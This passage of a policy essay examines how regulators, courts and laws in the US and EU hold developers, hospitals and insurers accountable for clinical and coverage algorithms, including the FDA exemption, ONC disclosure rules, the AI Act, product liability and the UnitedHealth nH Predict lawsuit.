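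The pneumonia models show a weakness in the exemption. If a company sold them today, the neural network would probably fail the last condition, because a doctor couldn't see the basis of its score. The logistic regression might pass, assuming that the decision to admit a patient isn't time-critical, even though it made the same mistake about asthma as the neural network. Each doctor would then have to notice the negative weight on asthma, and the trial by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that many would miss it.

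One defense of the exemption is that the FDA can't review every reminder and drug warning in American hospitals, and that it still regulates software that reads scans. This argument is reasonable for a warning that two drugs interact, which a doctor can quickly check. It is less convincing for a risk score built from 50 facts, even if the software lists them all.

### A disclosure rule that ends in December

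Hospitals had another source of information about tools that the FDA doesn't review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and certified products supported care in more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reported that from January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool. These included who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

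ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed removing this requirement and abolishing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule of 26 October 2026 abolished only 14 criteria, but it still dropped the AI disclosures. The 31 disclosures and the duty to manage risks both end on 28 December 2026.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that the cost of producing them discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the disclosures were mainly useful to the staff who choose, buy and check a hospital's software.

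ONC is probably right about clinicians, since a nurse has no time to read about training data when an alert goes off. But the commenters' point is stronger, because a hospital needs the developer's figures to check the developer's claims against its own results, as the University of Michigan did with the first Epic sepsis model. A hospital with enough bargaining power can still demand those figures in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. If the tool meets the conditions for the FDA's exemption, the FDA won't have checked it either.

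### Inspecting systems in use

The AI Act also puts duties on the deployer of a high-risk system, such as a hospital or bank. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system performs. If the deployer suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

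Six months is a short time to keep logs in medicine. If a patient's tumour is found a year after a program gave his scan a low score, the hospital may already have deleted the log, unless a law on medical records requires it to keep the log longer.

Logs can show whether human oversight is working. Suppose tests indicate that a triage program is wrong in 5% of cases, and the hospital's logs cover 5,000 patients. The nurse who oversees it should have come across about

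$5{,}000 \times 0.05 = 250$

mistakes. If she overrode the program twice, an inspector has good reason to think that she is approving whatever it proposes. The inspector doesn't need to know how the program works, and the nurse's training certificate wouldn't have told him this.

European authorities can also see the developer's documentation and the data it used for training and testing. They can demand the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements and if tests based on the data and documents have not been enough. Leaving the code until last makes sense for a neural network, because an inspector would learn more from running it on patients' records than from reading its code.

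An authority can detect problems with AI-assisted decisions from records alone, as the American pilot scheme WISeR shows. In six states, companies use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, will pay for certain treatments. The companies earn part of their fee from the money saved by refusals. In October 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published records it had obtained through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic, they show that within three months the agency that runs Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate refusals.

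In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and after clinicians had reviewed the rest, the approval rate was 84%. If the clinicians reversed none of the AI's approvals, they approved

$\dfrac{84-62}{100-62} \approx 58\%$

of the requests that it had not. This is a striking figure, though it doesn't show that the AI was wrong each time, since it may have been set up to pass doubtful cases to a person. The agency had not told the public about its demands, so it was checking the companies while patients had no way of checking the agency.

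### Orders and fines

Under the EU's AI Act, an authority can order a developer to correct, recall or stop selling a high-risk system that endangers people's health or rights, even if the developer has followed every rule. In the US, the FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device that would probably cause serious harm. In the UK, the MHRA can suspend sales of a device or have it recalled.

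Authorities can often order a system withdrawn without understanding its model. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security purposes for five years. The system had wrongly identified thousands of customers as shoplifters or troublemakers, and Rite Aid had not properly tested or monitored it. The commission could establish this from the chain's own alerts and procedures. Getting a system repaired is harder. An authority can order a developer to make a program that reads breast scans work as well for women with dense breasts as for other women, but someone has to work out how, and retraining may create new faults.

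Sometimes an authority only needs to change what a company tells its customers. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a language-model tool for summarising patients' conditions, and advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. The attorney general of Texas thought the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company agreed to describe its products' accuracy properly and to tell hospitals about the products' limits. It denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

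Under the AI Act, a company that breaks its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €2 billion is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Giving the authorities false information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. Under the GDPR, a controller that denies people their rights, as Dun & Bradstreet did, risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover.

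To fine a company, an authority usually needs to prove only that the company broke a duty, for example by not keeping logs. But these fines will do little for patients soon, because most of the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, and each EU country decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies, which include many hospitals.

### Making the developer pay for harm

A fine goes to the state, so an injured patient has to claim compensation separately. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, and it covers AI.

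The patient doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, so she can win even where there is a responsibility gap. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the system is opaque, she may be unable to prove that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

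The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets a court order the developer to disclose evidence once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

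Disclosure may not be enough, because the developer may not understand the model either. If the case is so complex that the patient would still find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

Records can sometimes show that a causal link is likely. Suppose a hospital used the pneumonia network and sent home asthmatic patients with low scores, and 3% of them died, compared with 1% of similar patients whom it admitted. The risk at home is $R = 3$ times as high, and the share of deaths at home that would not have happened in hospital is roughly

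$\dfrac{R-1}{R} = \dfrac{2}{3}$

A judge could reasonably conclude, without anyone having examined the network's weights, that being sent home probably caused any one of these deaths. The developer would reply that the two groups weren't comparable, or that the difference was due to chance. With only 100 patients in each group, there would be three deaths against one, and chance would be hard to rule out.

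The directive leaves out many of the people AI can harm. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a refused loan or discrimination. It is also aimed at developers and sellers, so a patient who thinks the hospital misused a good product must normally prove negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help with such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

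A developer can also escape liability in most EU countries if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers of opaque systems may try this defence, but it won't help them if an ordinary test, such as checking the scores of asthmatic patients, would have revealed the problem.

### An insurer's algorithm in court

American patients have to rely on older kinds of legal claim, and one lawsuit shows how far these can reach. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plan, a form of Medicare that private insurers run. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, recounts that UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

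In November 2023 his estate and others sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need. A company spokesperson told Becker's, a trade publication, that the tool only helps inform families and staff about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

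News reports often say that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%. That figure comes from the complaint, in which the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, and 180 would succeed. Because nobody would have tested the other 99,800 refusals, the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if they were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. Patients presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true rate is probably well below 90%, but we can't tell from the appeals how far below.

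Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also gives figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. They refused 3.2 million requests, patients appealed against about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about a tenth of all refusals, and might have overturned more if more patients had appealed. Some of the overturned refusals may have been correct when the insurer made them, because patients can add new evidence on appeal.

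The judge found that federal law overrode several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. UnitedHealth's policy documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the central question is who made them. The company's records are the best evidence of that, and the court may never need to decide how accurate nH Predict is.

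In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) set out what the company had to hand over:

| UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth need not disclose |
|---|---|
| How nH Predict works, what it was for and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| Who designed, built and approved it | Analyses of whether decisions met accepted medical standards |
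| What its AI review board said about it, and who sits on the board | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Savings it expected on care after hospital when it bought the tool's maker, naviHealth | Its overall profits |
| How it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |

The left-hand column contains much of what an actor must explain under Bovens's definition of accountability. The incentives may matter most. According to Potter, internal documents show that in 2023 naviHealth wanted rehabilitation stays to be within 1% of the program's predicted length, about five hours for a 20-day stay, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the documents do show this, they are strong evidence that the prediction was more than a guide, and understanding them requires no knowledge of the model.

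The court also ordered records from as early as January 2017, two and a half years before UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after. The order cites a US Senate investigation, which found that the company's refusals of care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This comparison can't separate the program's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time, which is a reason to want the staff records as well.

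The court's refusal to order disclosure of the data and rules makes sense for a contract claim. It would be a serious obstacle if the plaintiffs had to show that the predictions were bad for some group, such as patients who live alone. They could try to show this from the results, but they couldn't find out whether the program used living alone as a factor.

The case is also slow. The company needed an extension until 29 April to produce the documents, and blamed the difficulty of collecting nearly nine years of records, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* reports. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). That date may slip, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence and told both sides to propose new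 deadlines. Even a trial in December 2027 would come more than five years after Lokken's injury. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the place of doctors.

The plaintiffs argue that customers overpaid for policies that promised a proper review (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth's new defence relies on a doctrine under which courts don't second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. If the defence succeeds, the plaintiffs could prove that a program made the decisions and still lose part of their claim for compensation.

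### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Some states specify by law who may refuse care. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers may still use AI, but it must take account of the patient's own history and circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. State officials can inspect the tools and fine insurers. A 2025 Texas law goes further and bars automated systems from making such a refusal, even in part.

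These laws would probably not have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California or Texas, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage plans. Federal rules in force since 2024 do require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a doctor or another suitable professional review any refusal made on medical grounds.

A clinician's signature on a refusal may not show that the clinician reviewed the claim. Potter reports that the complaint in a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. At that speed, a doctor could sign refusals without opening the files and still comply with a law that specifies only who must decide. Arizona has tried to prevent this with a law, in force since July 2026, that requires an insurer's medical director to review each such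 refusal personally and use independent judgement.

Independent judgement is harder to verify than a signature, but a regulator can look for evidence of it. The regulator can ask how long each review took, how often doctors disagreed with the program, and whether those who disagreed often were paid less or disciplined. None of this requires an explanation of the program's output. To dispute a refusal, the patient does need reasons that refer to his own condition, and a doctor who has read his file can give them.

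### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Companies object that these demands are expensive. The US government expects its new rule on health record software to save $1.55 billion, though that figure covers every requirement the rule removes, not only the AI disclosures. The EU cited a heavier than expected burden as a reason for postponing its own rules. Disclosure does cost developers money, but removing the duty can shift the work to their customers. Suppose a developer needs 100 hours to document its sepsis model, and each of the 731 hospitals that used Epic's newer version in 2025 would need 20 hours to find out the same facts. If the developer doesn't document the model, the hospitals would need 14,620 hours in total, and any that can't spare the time would use the model without knowing how well it works.

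The objection is stronger when two laws require the same evidence. If a company has already documented its scan program under medical device law, documenting it again for the AI Act helps neither the company nor patients. The EU's plan to limit duplicate duties is sensible if the Commission checks that the other law covers the same risks.

Companies also fear that disclosure will give away their secrets. The Minnesota order shows that a court can require a company to reveal much about a program's purpose and use without requiring its source code. The Product Liability Directive and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling also let a court see material while keeping it from competitors. That protects the company, but the patient may have to pay an expert to examine the material, and few patients can afford one for a modest claim. A regulator can spread that cost by inspecting the program once on behalf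 of all patients.

The most serious objection is that companies will produce the paperwork and change nothing else. ONC's finding that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures gives this some support. A developer can list every limitation of a program in instructions that nobody on the ward reads, and a hospital can appoint an overseer who never overrules anything. Rules that require only that a document exist encourage this. Regulators can make it harder by comparing documents with results. If a developer's instructions say that a program finds 80% of sepsis cases, a regulator can ask hospitals what share it found. If an insurer's doctors overrule its program once in 10,000 cases, the regulator can have other doctors review a random sample of 200 refusals.
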